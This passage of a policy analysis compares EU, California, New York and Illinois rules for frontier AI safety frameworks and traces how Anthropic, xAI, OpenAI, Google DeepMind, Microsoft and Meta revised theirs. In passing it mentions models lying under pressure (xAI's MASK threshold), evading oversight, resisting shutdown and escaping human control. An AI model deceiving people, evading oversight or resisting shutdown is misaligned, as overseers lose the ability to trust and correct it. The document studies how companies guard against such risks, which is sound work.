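If the company has also signed the EU Code and its new text counts as confirmed on 1 March, it has to give the AI Office access to the text, with a changelog, by Monday 8 March. The AI Office would then have the new threshold a week before the model came out and more than three weeks before the company had to publish that threshold.

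### New York's first text and its replacement

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, and the original text was quite different from California's. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it covered developers based on their spending on computing power, not their revenue. They had to write "safety and security protocols" to reduce the risk of a critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

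The June text was stricter about how developers wrote these protocols. Requirements had to be specific enough for a reader to readily determine whether the developer had followed them, a standard that a promise to test "regularly" would probably not have met. The developer also had to describe its testing procedures in detail and name senior staff responsible for compliance.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). She and the legislative leaders had already agreed to replace much of it. In a statement quoted by Government Technology, she described the law as building on California's and creating "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

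The replacement took another three months. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, the second chamber passed the amendment on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals and replaces the entire earlier article and moves the start date to 1 January 2027.

The RAISE Act's original text was due to take effect 90 days after it became law. Counting from 19 December, that was 19 March 2026, eight days before Hochul signed the amendment. On a literal reading, the stricter original text may have been in force for about a week. This probably made no practical difference, because lawmakers had already agreed on the 2027 date and companies were preparing for it.

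The new text follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. It has the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same ten matters. It also has the same yearly review, 30-day rule, grounds for redaction and contents of transparency reports. The legislature copied California's findings too, including the one about voluntary frameworks and a reference to AI's benefits for wildfire forecasting.

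A large developer that complies with SB 53 has therefore already done most of the work on the framework itself. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each matter, whereas California asks how it "approaches" each one. This difference could give New York grounds to reject a vague framework that California would accept. But New York's wording is much weaker than the June requirement, because a company can describe its procedures at length without making promises that anyone could check.

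### What still differs in New York

Much of the difference between New York's law and California's is in what developers must tell the state and how quickly. New York gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it cannot gain time by keeping an investigation open once the evidence is fairly clear. Both states define an incident the same way, so New York's shorter deadline does not cover a theft of model weights that has injured nobody.

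The reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Large frontier developers will also send DIGIT their summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months by default. Under California's law, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule and inform the state, but in New York it needs DIGIT's agreement.

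New York will also know which companies consider themselves large frontier developers. No such company may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The New York State Senate text requires the statement to give

- the names under which the company does business, and its addresses;
- its owners, including everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more if the company is privately held;
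- three contacts who can answer questions from the state.

Companies have to renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes hands or the information changes materially. They also share the office's running costs. DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have filed, which will give readers an official starting point for checking which companies should have frameworks. The list will not include a company that wrongly believes it is exempt, but it will make that company's absence easier to notice.

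A company may not operate without a statement, and the penalty for failing to file one is $1,000 a day plus any share of the costs it owes. For other failures by a large frontier developer, including not following its own framework, the state Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

DIGIT can write further rules to implement the RAISE Act, a power no California agency has under SB 53. It can consider additional reporting and publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. One example in the statute is a rule that developers send the office their frameworks, which the statute itself currently requires them only to publish. Such a rule would bring New York closer to the EU's system, in which a regulator holds the text and knows when it arrived.

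Unlike California's law, New York's Act has no protections for whistleblowers, so an employee in New York who discovers that a company is ignoring its framework would have to rely on other laws for protection.

The New York Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. This limit is unlikely to exclude a developer that sells access to its models over the internet. Accredited universities in New York are exempt when they do academic research, as is Empire AI, the state's public-private computing consortium.

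### Preparing for 1 January 2027

New York began setting up the office well before the Act's start date. In September 2026 Hochul appointed Marc Gilman as deputy director for the RAISE Act. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* described him as DIGIT's first full-time hire. More staff were to join over the following weeks and months. On 10 November the state opened the portal where companies register and file, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

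Large frontier developers operating in New York must register by 1 January 2027, when their other duties begin. The state can take action against those that do not. A spokesperson declined to give reporters details of how it would do so, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

The Department of Financial Services has set some of the deadlines in guidance. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that developers should file their summaries about internal use within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. If the first period is January to March 2027, the first summary will be due by 30 April. The Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, so companies will face both supervision by the department and a legal enforcement team from the start.

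New York has also launched a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate AI systems independently. The Paypers reported that the centre will work with DIGIT to review companies' safety frameworks. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* pointed out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, which is a likely weakness. If a developer redacted the important numbers in its framework, reviewers would have little to assess unless DIGIT used its rule-making power to obtain the full text.

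The new start date will probably leave few clear traces in the frameworks. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a framework to name the law it satisfies. Developers can meet the duty with their standing policy or write a separate compliance document, as Anthropic did for California. A developer whose existing text covers the ten matters in enough detail could comply in New York on 1 January 2027 without publishing anything new. If a developer revises its framework in December 2026 and mentions the RAISE Act, that will be good evidence that New York's date influenced the revision, but the lack of a mention will not show that the developer ignored the Act.

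### Illinois and the four regimes compared

Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York requires. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) counts it as the third state law of its kind. Developers will also have to publish a framework and, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, update it every year. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*,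 but MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the signature, expected most of the practical duties to begin by 2028. The date matters more for the audits than for the frameworks, because nearly every developer that Illinois covers will already have to publish a framework under the laws of California and New York.

The table compares when each regime requires a framework, who receives it and how soon a developer must act after changing it.

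| Regime | Trigger | Recipient of the framework | First deadline | Deadline after a revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code | Signing the Code and providing a model with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | The AI Office, unredacted; the public gets a summary only where necessary | Confirm four weeks after notifying the Commission or two weeks before release, whichever is earlier; file within five business days | Five business days after confirming the update |
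| SB 53 (California) | Being a large frontier developer: over 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue | The public, on the developer's website | 1 January 2026, or the day the developer first qualifies | 30 days after a material modification, with a justification |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same thresholds, for models with a link to New York | The public, on the developer's website; DIGIT could require a copy by rule | 1 January 2027, or the day the developer first qualifies; registration is also due by 1 January | 30 days after a material modification, with a justification |
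| SB 315 (Illinois) | Being a large frontier developer | The public | In effect from 1 January 2027; most practical duties by 2028, according to MS Law Group | Yearly update, according to LegiScan |

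## Documents written to comply with the new laws

Anthropic and xAI published frameworks naming SB 53 shortly before it took effect, and OpenAI followed in May 2026. The timing alone does not show that the legal deadlines caused these documents. Companies also publish new frameworks when they launch a model, when a scheduled review comes round or when they change their minds about a risk, and any of these can fall near a legal date by chance. Four tests help to separate the cases:

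- The developer says that it published the document because of a law.
- The text uses terms that come from the law.
- The publication date is close to a legal deadline.
- Nothing else, such as a model launch or a scheduled review, explains the publication equally well.

No single test can show that a document was written to comply with the new laws. A company might present a document as compliance when it would have published it anyway. Legislators borrowed much of their vocabulary from the companies, so words like "threshold" and "safeguard" are weak evidence. The term "systemic risk" is better evidence of EU influence, and so is a section on harmful manipulation, which SB 53 does not cover. For California, the clearest sign is the statutory definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage.

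A document's publication date can also mislead readers about which law it was written for. Anthropic published its compliance document on 19 December 2025, the day Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act. Judged by date alone, the document would fit New York's law better than California's. Outsiders rarely know a company's internal timetable, so it is hard for them to be certain that a document passes the fourth test.

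The table applies the timing test to the version dates that Zhu collected. The EU dates are only rough guides because the EU Code's deadlines differ by company.

| Published | Document | Nearest legal date | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 August 2025 | xAI, Risk Management Framework | EU duties begin, 2 August 2025 | 18 days after |
| 19 December 2025 | Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | SB 53 takes effect, 1 January 2026 | 13 days before |
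| 30 December 2025 | xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | SB 53 takes effect | 2 days before |
| 2 March 2026 | Anthropic, version 1.1 | SB 53 takes effect | 60 days after |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | EU enforcement begins, 2 August 2026 | 66 days before |
| 8 June 2026 | Anthropic, version 1.2 | EU enforcement begins | 55 days before |
| 30 June 2026 | xAI, revised framework | EU enforcement begins | 33 days before |
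| 24 July 2026 | Anthropic, version 2 | EU enforcement begins | 9 days before |

### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

The first version of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework passes all four tests. Anthropic opened its announcement with the date SB 53 would take effect, and presented the framework as the one the law required it to publish. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described Anthropic as the first major AI company to detail how it would comply. Anthropic did not tie the announcement to a new model, and it did not revise its standing policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between May 2025 and February 2026.

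The framework covered cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and sabotage by AI systems or loss of control over them. It set out tiers for judging a model's capabilities in each area, and described Anthropic's safeguards, its protection of model weights and its response to incidents. Anthropic wrote that much of this had evolved from practices it had followed for years. There is good evidence that Anthropic wrote the document to meet the deadline, but much less that it adopted the practices for that reason.

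SB 53 determined when Anthropic published the framework, but later versions also show the influence of the EU Code. Anthropic said from the start that it would also use the document for "other regulatory requirements". In the changelog, which Zhu reproduces, Anthropic recorded on 2 March 2026 that it had revised its tiers for "all four systemic risk categories" and introduced "nascent" tiers for harmful manipulation. "Systemic risk" is the EU's term, and the Code names the same four categories, including manipulation, which SB 53 gave Anthropic no reason to add.

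Until March, Anthropic's public framework had none of the manipulation tiers that the Code requires. Anthropic may still have been on time, because it could have included the tiers in the full text that it must give the AI Office.

The later revisions are easier to understand beside those of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Date | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
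| 19 December 2025 | | Version 1 |
| 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 | |
| 2 March 2026 | | Version 1.1: revised tiers in all four categories, first tiers for manipulation |
| 2 April 2026 | Version 3.1 | |
| 29 April 2026 | Version 3.2 | |
| 26 May 2026 | Version 3.3 | |
| 8 June 2026 | | Version 1.2: revised thresholds for automated AI research and for new chemical or biological weapons |
| 8 July 2026 | Version 3.4 | |
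| 24 July 2026 | | Version 2: automated research threshold revised again |

Version 2 does well on the timing test, since it came out nine days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. But in the changelog, Anthropic said it made the update to align the automated research threshold with version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published 16 days earlier. It also explained some of the wording changes in version 1.2 as matching versions 3.1 and 3.2 of the policy. For version 1.1, it cited its "evolving threat models and capability assessments". That version came out six days after the policy's biggest rewrite, which suggests that the same work lay behind both.

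So these three revisions fail the fourth test, at least as evidence for a deadline. Anthropic mostly changes its voluntary policy first, then updates the compliance document to match. SB 53 requires the company to follow the threshold for automated AI research in its compliance document, but Anthropic has changed that threshold to match its voluntary policy, which the law does not govern.

Readers cannot check what the changes did. When Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from the portal that hosts the framework, leaving only the July text and the changelog. In the June entry, Anthropic says it revised its threshold for new chemical or biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", but not whether the threshold went up or down. Anthropic promises in the framework to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material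 update. This closely follows SB 53's 30-day rule but adds the changelog.

### Why a company would keep two documents

Anthropic says it keeps its compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy because the framework meets the legal requirements, while the policy sets out what the company believes best practice should be, including where that goes beyond or differs from the law.

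The two documents also cover different risks. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the Responsible Scaling Policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields such as AI development, while Anthropic studies cybersecurity separately. SB 53 and the EU Code both cover cyberattacks, and the Code also requires tiers for harmful manipulation. With only one document, Anthropic would have had to extend the policy to every risk on the legislators' lists, whether or not it thought the risk belonged there.

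Legal exposure is probably another reason for the separation, though Anthropic does not give it. A company that breaks a promise in its SB 53 framework risks a civil penalty, while breaking one in a voluntary policy mainly brings criticism. A cautious lawyer would therefore want the binding document to include only promises the company is sure it can keep, with the more ambitious ones elsewhere. The Act still partly covers the voluntary policy, because it prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them.

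Keeping the compliance framework separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy makes the voluntary policy easier to change. If only the compliance framework counts as Anthropic's framework under SB 53, Anthropic can change the Responsible Scaling Policy without having to publish a justification. By the end of July 2026, it had revised the policy five times that year and the compliance framework three times. Anthropic loosened several of its unilateral commitments in Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, two months after publishing the compliance framework. It explained that decision at length, although SB 53 did not require it to on this reading.

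This is in tension with Anthropic's argument for SB 53 in December, when it wrote that by formalising existing practices, the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". The law can do this only for commitments that a company includes in the document it designates for compliance.

A company can also move commitments between the two documents without readers noticing. Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy contained detailed plans for security audits, including independent checks of the threat modelling, sample-based audits of whether controls worked, and tests by renowned outside experts. Zhu found that these plans were gone from version 3.0. Their closest counterpart was in the compliance framework, where Anthropic writes that its security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Anthropic did not connect the two in its account of version 3.0.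 The new wording is much vaguer but, unlike the old wording, it is in the document that California's Attorney General can enforce.

### xAI's versions from 2025 to 2026

xAI published its first draft on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. None of the legal duties had begun, and the Seoul Commitments explain the date well. A second draft followed on 20 February. Zhu traced 42 commitments from the first draft to the second and found one material change, which weakened a commitment.

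xAI published its finished Risk Management Framework on 20 August 2025, just over six months after the first draft. It is unclear whether the EU's duties prompted xAI to finish it. They had begun 18 days earlier, and xAI is a signatory of the Code's Safety and Security chapter. But xAI also had an obvious reason to complete a draft that was already on its website, and the Code did not require it to publish the full text. Zhu found 34 material changes from the second draft, with 17 commitments weakened or removed, 10 strengthened and 7 added. xAI did not publish an explanation of these changes or those in any later version.

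Two days later, xAI replaced the August file without giving it a new version label. The only change was that xAI had removed "AISI", a common abbreviation for a government AI safety or security institute, from a list of organisations that had helped identify topics for its biological weapons filters. Zhu did not count this as a material change.

The version of 30 December 2025 is a much clearer case. xAI (2025) states near the top that the document complies with SB 53, and a footnote quotes the Act's full definition of catastrophic risk. xAI changed the title to *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, close to the Act's own term, "frontier AI framework". It also attached a disclosure about its training data at the end, under another California law, AB 2013. These details and the date, two days before SB 53 took effect, leave little doubt that the Act prompted the new version.

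However, most of the text was not new. Zhu found nine material changes since August: five additions, three changes that strengthened a commitment and one that weakened a commitment. xAI already had a recent framework and needed to make fairly few changes before calling it compliant.

Some passages address one of the Act's ten matters very briefly. For example, xAI addresses the internal use of models most directly in a single sentence, where it says it reviews "catastrophic risks like oversight evasion before extensive rollout". It does not say there who carries out the review, what tests they use or what result would stop the rollout.

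Other parts were specific enough that anyone with the test results could check whether xAI had kept to them. xAI would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark. It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The MASK limit is very loose, since a model could lie in 49 percent of cases and pass.

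Neither number appears in the version of 30 June 2026, which takes much of its structure and language from the EU Code (xAI, 2026). xAI's footnotes credit the Code for the document's terminology and its four main risk areas. The December version had two main categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. The June version has four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; offensive cybersecurity; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. xAI also adopted phrases that a Californian company would be unlikely to choose on its own, such as "systemic risk acceptance determination" and "making available on the market".

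The June text does not mention California's Act. The omission has no legal significance, but it suggests that xAI was writing for a different regulator. The date, about a month before the Commission could begin to impose fines, fits this explanation. The footnotes nearly pass the first test as well, although xAI uses them to give the sources of its terms, not its reasons for revising the document.

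xAI may have rewritten the cyber section because models had become more capable, rather than because of the deadline. In December, it wrote that outside assessments placed its models below a human professional at realistic offensive cyber tasks, so it relied on training them to refuse clearly criminal requests. By June, it wrote that frontier models could meaningfully help people find weaknesses and develop attacks, and it added filters and monitoring to its defences against cyber misuse.

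The EU-style text is stricter than the old one in one respect. In December, xAI allowed for the possibility that the benefits of a release could outweigh the risks found by a particular benchmark. In June, it committed to proceed with a model only if it had determined that the systemic risks were acceptable, with a margin of safety. But the June text gives no figures for what is acceptable, and it refers to "risk tiers for each systemic risk category" without defining them, even though the Code requires them. xAI may have defined these tiers in the text it gives the AI Office, but the public text no longer includes the two numerical limits published in December.

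Zhu counted 44 material changes between the December and June versions and found no published account of them. Of these changes, 24 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Replacing numerical limits with a general statement about acceptable risk is almost certainly a material modification, for which SB 53 requires a published justification.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its compliance document on 28 May 2026, 147 days after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI (2026) said the document was meant to explain how the company's safety and security practices align with emerging legal requirements, and named both SB 53 and the EU Code.

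The introduction to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the document as both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the separate Safety and Security Framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU Code. This is rare public evidence that a company has written a fuller text for the EU, though it does not show when OpenAI finished or filed that text.

The document combines wording from both laws. OpenAI uses "systemic" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks. Its definition includes California's figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It leaves out the serious injuries that California also counts, although the broader phrase "severe harm" could cover them. The four risk categories come from the EU Code, but under one of them, loss of control, OpenAI includes California's list of autonomous conduct that would be murder,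 assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

OpenAI sets out three tiers for three of the four categories. A model reaches the second tier for chemical and biological threats if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. The "High" level in the Preparedness Framework uses the same baseline, so OpenAI seems to have renamed its existing threshold for the legal document. Most of the loss of control tiers are "exploratory", with an exception for AI self-improvement. OpenAI has published no tiers for the fourth category, harmful manipulation, and argues that monitoring after release addresses much of that risk better than testing beforehand.

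The document clearly passes the first two tests. The laws most likely caused OpenAI to write it, but SB 53's start date cannot explain its timing, because it came out almost five months later.

The EU's enforcement date may explain the timing. Infobae's *Desde las marcas de agua hasta la ciberdefensa* (2026), published the day enforcement began, reports that OpenAI presented the framework as part of how it was adapting to EU law. This shows that OpenAI found the framework useful for that date, but it had published the framework two months earlier without linking the timing to August. A model launch is another possible explanation, since OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June.

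### What OpenAI relied on before May

SB 53 required OpenAI to have a published framework during those 147 days, assuming it was already a large frontier developer when the duty began on 1 January. It almost certainly relied on its Preparedness Framework. The version then in force dated from April 2025, more than five months before Newsom signed the Act.

The best evidence that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is also its SB 53 framework comes from a dispute in February 2026. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, whose wording it admitted was "ambiguous", and that it was confident it complied with SB 53. If OpenAI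 had designated a different document for California, its simplest defence would have been to say so, but it argued about the framework's meaning instead.

In its May document, OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least once every 12 months, counting from the dates the laws took effect rather than from publication. OpenAI therefore seems to accept that its obligations began before the document existed.

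Companies could legitimately rely on an older text that addressed the Act's ten matters, but the February dispute shows the disadvantage of doing so. OpenAI had written the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary policy, in language that left room for interpretation, and a watchdog was now reading it as a set of legal obligations. A separate document would let OpenAI choose its binding words more carefully, though OpenAI has not said that this was its motive. It gives much the same explanation as Anthropic, that the Preparedness Framework can go beyond the law, use other definitions of catastrophic risk and apply to models below the legal thresholds for computing power.

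Keeping two documents has created a new problem for OpenAI. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* reports that OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework, which has its own levels. Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* reports the Midas Project's objection that OpenAI has not published the risk assessments promised in the new framework, including for loss of control. OpenAI says that it complies and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. Whoever is right, a company that rates its models on one scale but designates a document with another scale for legal purposes has to show how the two correspond.

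### Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA

A large developer could also comply with SB 53 without writing anything new. According to Zhu, when the law took effect on 1 January 2026, Google DeepMind's current framework was from 22 September 2025, and those of Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA were from February 2025. Microsoft issued a new version in February 2026, Meta on 7 April and Google DeepMind on 17 April. Zhu lists no second version from Amazon or NVIDIA.

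Zhu's collection includes separate compliance documents from only Anthropic and OpenAI. This is weak evidence about whether other companies have such documents, because Zhu gathered companion documents to see where commitments had moved, not to survey how companies comply with SB 53.

All five companies easily pass the revenue test, so whether the duty applied to them depends on the test for computing power. Google is very probably covered because it is a leading developer, and Meta probably is too. Amazon and NVIDIA are harder to judge because they earn much of their AI revenue by providing computing power or chips to other developers. Microsoft also sells access to models that OpenAI trained, which would not by itself make Microsoft their developer.

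Ten months after the Act took effect, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still included which companies such policies should cover in its list of design choices facing California.

In the changelog for the February version of its framework, Microsoft explicitly attributed one change to the law, "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Microsoft had previously promised to discuss possible improvements to the framework every six months. It now promises to do so at least every twelve, which matches the yearly review that SB 53 and the EU Code both require. This passes the first test for a single commitment, but the law led Microsoft to promise the discussion half as often.

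### Whether a law produced anyone's first framework

All twelve developers in Zhu's collection had published a first framework by 17 February 2025, months before the EU Code and SB 53 were finalized. The laws could have prompted a first framework only if the developer acted well ahead of them.

METR listed the same twelve developers in December 2025, and Zhu's later study, which includes versions up to July 2026, added none. This suggests but does not prove that no well-known developer published its first framework in the first months of the legal duties. Zhu set out to follow revisions by an established group and might have missed a new framework from a smaller company.

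Mistral AI missed the Seoul deadline but later signed the full EU Code. It is absent from both METR's list and Zhu's. If it provides a model with systemic risk, the law may have made it write a safety framework when the Seoul pledge did not, though outsiders could not tell from its website. The Commission's list of models with systemic risk could show whether the duty applies to Mistral.

California's law would require Mistral to publish such a framework only if it counted as a large frontier developer. That depends partly on revenue, and Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that a developer's affiliates could include major investors, whose revenue would then count too. On that reading, a young company with modest sales and a very large corporate investor could be a large frontier developer as soon as it began a big enough training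 run. If California adopts a narrower reading, the Act will mostly apply to companies that had already published a framework voluntarily.

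## Standing policies revised in 2025 and 2026

xAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta and Naver all revised their standing policies between September 2025 and July 2026. In this section, a law "caused" a revision if the company would probably not have published a new version at that time without it, as with xAI's framework of 30 December 2025. It only "shaped" the revision if the new text follows legal requirements but was published for another reason, such as a model launch. For several revisions, the public evidence doesn't show that a law did either.

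OpenAI and Anthropic had also revised their policies in the spring of 2025, before the EU published its final Code. Those versions show what the two companies changed when no law required them to have a framework.

### Google DeepMind's versions 3.0 and 3.1

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025, seven weeks after the EU duties began and one week before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Google DeepMind (2025) said the update drew on its work with experts in industry, academia and government, lessons from earlier versions, and evolving best practices. "Best practices" could include the EU Code, which Google has signed, but none of these reasons is explicitly legal.

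The first change Google DeepMind listed was a new "Critical Capability Level" for harmful manipulation. The company uses that term for the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quoted the new level's definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts.

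Version 3.0 added a risk that the EU Code names and used the Code's exact term for it. As a signatory, Google has committed to setting measurable tiers for that risk. SB 53 cannot explain the addition, because it does not cover manipulation and was not yet law at the time.

The opening sentence of Google DeepMind's framework may also show EU influence. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, refers to the powerful capabilities of future models. *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) refers to "high-impact capabilities", the phrase in the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. This is weaker evidence, because Google DeepMind could have added the phrase in version 2.0 in February 2025, six months before the EU duties began.

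Google DeepMind also had its own reason to add manipulation, because it was studying the subject. In September, a representative told Axios that the company had developed a new suite of manipulation evaluations. In a post the following March, Google DeepMind (2026) described experiments that measured people's attitudes, randomly assigned them to a baseline without AI or one of two AI conditions, and then measured their attitudes and behaviour again. It called the new capability level "exploratory". The company may well have planned this research before the Code was final in July.

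The date is even less informative, because Google DeepMind has revised its framework about every seven to nine months. It left 263 days between its first and second versions, 230 between the second and third, and 207 between the third and version 3.1. At that pace, a new version would have been due in autumn 2025 regardless of what the EU did.

One change runs against the Code, which asks for measurable tiers. In version 2.0 of Google's framework, a threshold for automated AI research referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Zhu found that version 3.0 refers only to acceleration "from historical rates". A company redrafting its thresholds mainly for the AI Office would have had good reason to keep the figure, though Google may have given the AI Office a more precise text than the one it published.

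The EU Code probably gave Google DeepMind a reason to turn its work on manipulation into a formal risk level in version 3.0, but there is no good evidence that the Code caused the revision.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework followed on 17 April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it was the company's only version without a press release. It still lists harmful manipulation as a misuse risk, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its other main risk group covers automated AI research and misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

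The contents page of version 3.1 lists a section called "Past Updates and Changes". The company had explained its changes for versions 2.0 and 3.0 in blog posts. A list of changes inside the document looks like the changelog the EU Code requires, and it might also serve as the justification SB 53 requires for a material modification.

But Zhu found that Google DeepMind had already added an "Updates and changes" page to version 2.0 in March 2025 to record a corrected link, months before the Code was final. The lack of a press release does not settle the matter either. SB 53 requires the company to publish changes on its website but not to announce them, so a legal update could be released as quietly as a routine one. Version 3.1 fits the company's usual interval between updates, and the evidence does not show that either law influenced it.

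### Microsoft's slower review

Microsoft provides the best evidence that the laws affected a standing policy. In the changelog of its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), it describes the February 2026 version as a "one year update following finalization" of the EU Code, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53. Microsoft named the RAISE Act about eleven months before the law was to take effect, and before New York had enacted the replacement text.

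The laws clearly influenced Microsoft's framework. Under the first version, from February 2025, Microsoft tracked three capabilities: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and advanced autonomy. It has now added loss of control and harmful manipulation, the two risks on the EU Code's list that were missing. It defines loss of control almost exactly as the Code does, as a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

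Microsoft also tied its testing to the laws by running a first round of tests, for early signs of dangerous capabilities, on any model that falls under frontier rules such as the EU AI Act, SB 53 or the RAISE Act. If Microsoft fine-tunes a model using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, it tests the result as well. When it does not know how much computing power another company used for the original, it assumes 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, so fine-tuning with more than about 3.3 × 10^24 operations triggers the tests.

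Microsoft sets out four risk levels, from low to critical, for weapons, cyber operations and autonomy. For the new risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, it says only that it is researching how to test models and what level of risk to accept. The Code requires measurable tiers for both, so the public text would not be enough for a model with systemic risk, though Microsoft may have included the tiers in a text for the AI Office.

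Two passages concern revisions to the framework. In one, Microsoft promises to publish material revisions within 30 days of adopting them, the period set by SB 53, but does not mention the justification that SB 53 also requires. The other replaces the six-monthly discussion of the framework with a yearly one.

Microsoft now reviews its policy yearly, the minimum under both laws, though neither law required it to review less often than before. Zhu observes that the changelog lists the change but not whether reviews became more or less frequent. A reader would need the old version to see that Microsoft had relaxed its commitment.

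Here the law sets a slower pace than the voluntary promise it replaced, though the practical loss may be small. Microsoft had only promised a discussion, and it published no new version during the framework's first year. It still promises to check models for early signs of dangerous capabilities at least every six months.

Microsoft's explanation is credible partly because it does not attribute every change to legislation. Microsoft cites "emerging industry standards" for changing how often it repeats its more thorough tests, which suggests that its legal references explain specific changes rather than the whole update.

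Microsoft published the first version of its framework on 8 February 2025 and dated the second February 2026, without giving a day. The one-year anniversary explains that timing at least as well as SB 53 does. Microsoft might have published an update then even without the new laws, but the laws shaped its content.

### Meta's new framework and Muse Spark

Until April 2026, Meta used version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework. Both February and July 2025 appear as dates for that version. A July release would have come just before the EU duties began and might have looked like preparation for them.

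The evidence supports a February publication date. Zhu dates the file labelled version 1.1 to 3 February 2025. The changelog in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* gives the same date for the initial version and has no other entry before April 2026. In version 1.1, Meta linked the document to the Seoul Commitments, which fits publication a week before the Paris summit.

Zhu found that Meta replaced the file for version 1.1 of its framework on 28 March 2025 without changing the version label. The original framework covered models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. Meta deleted "match or", so the framework no longer covered a model that only equalled its best competitors. Meta's changelog does not list this edit. It quotes the narrower March definition as the old one, under an entry that implies nothing changed between February 2025 and April 2026.

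Meta published the second version on 7 April 2026 and renamed it the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The next day, it released Muse Spark, which Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) described as the first in a new series of language models from its Superintelligence Labs. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented the model and the framework together. It attributed the update to the need for protections to keep pace with more capable AI, and did not mention any law.

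The framework does not name SB 53 or the EU Code either, but several of its provisions follow them closely.

| What Meta wrote | Closest legal provision |
| --- | --- |
| A model counts as frontier AI if its training used at least 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | SB 53's computing threshold and method of counting |
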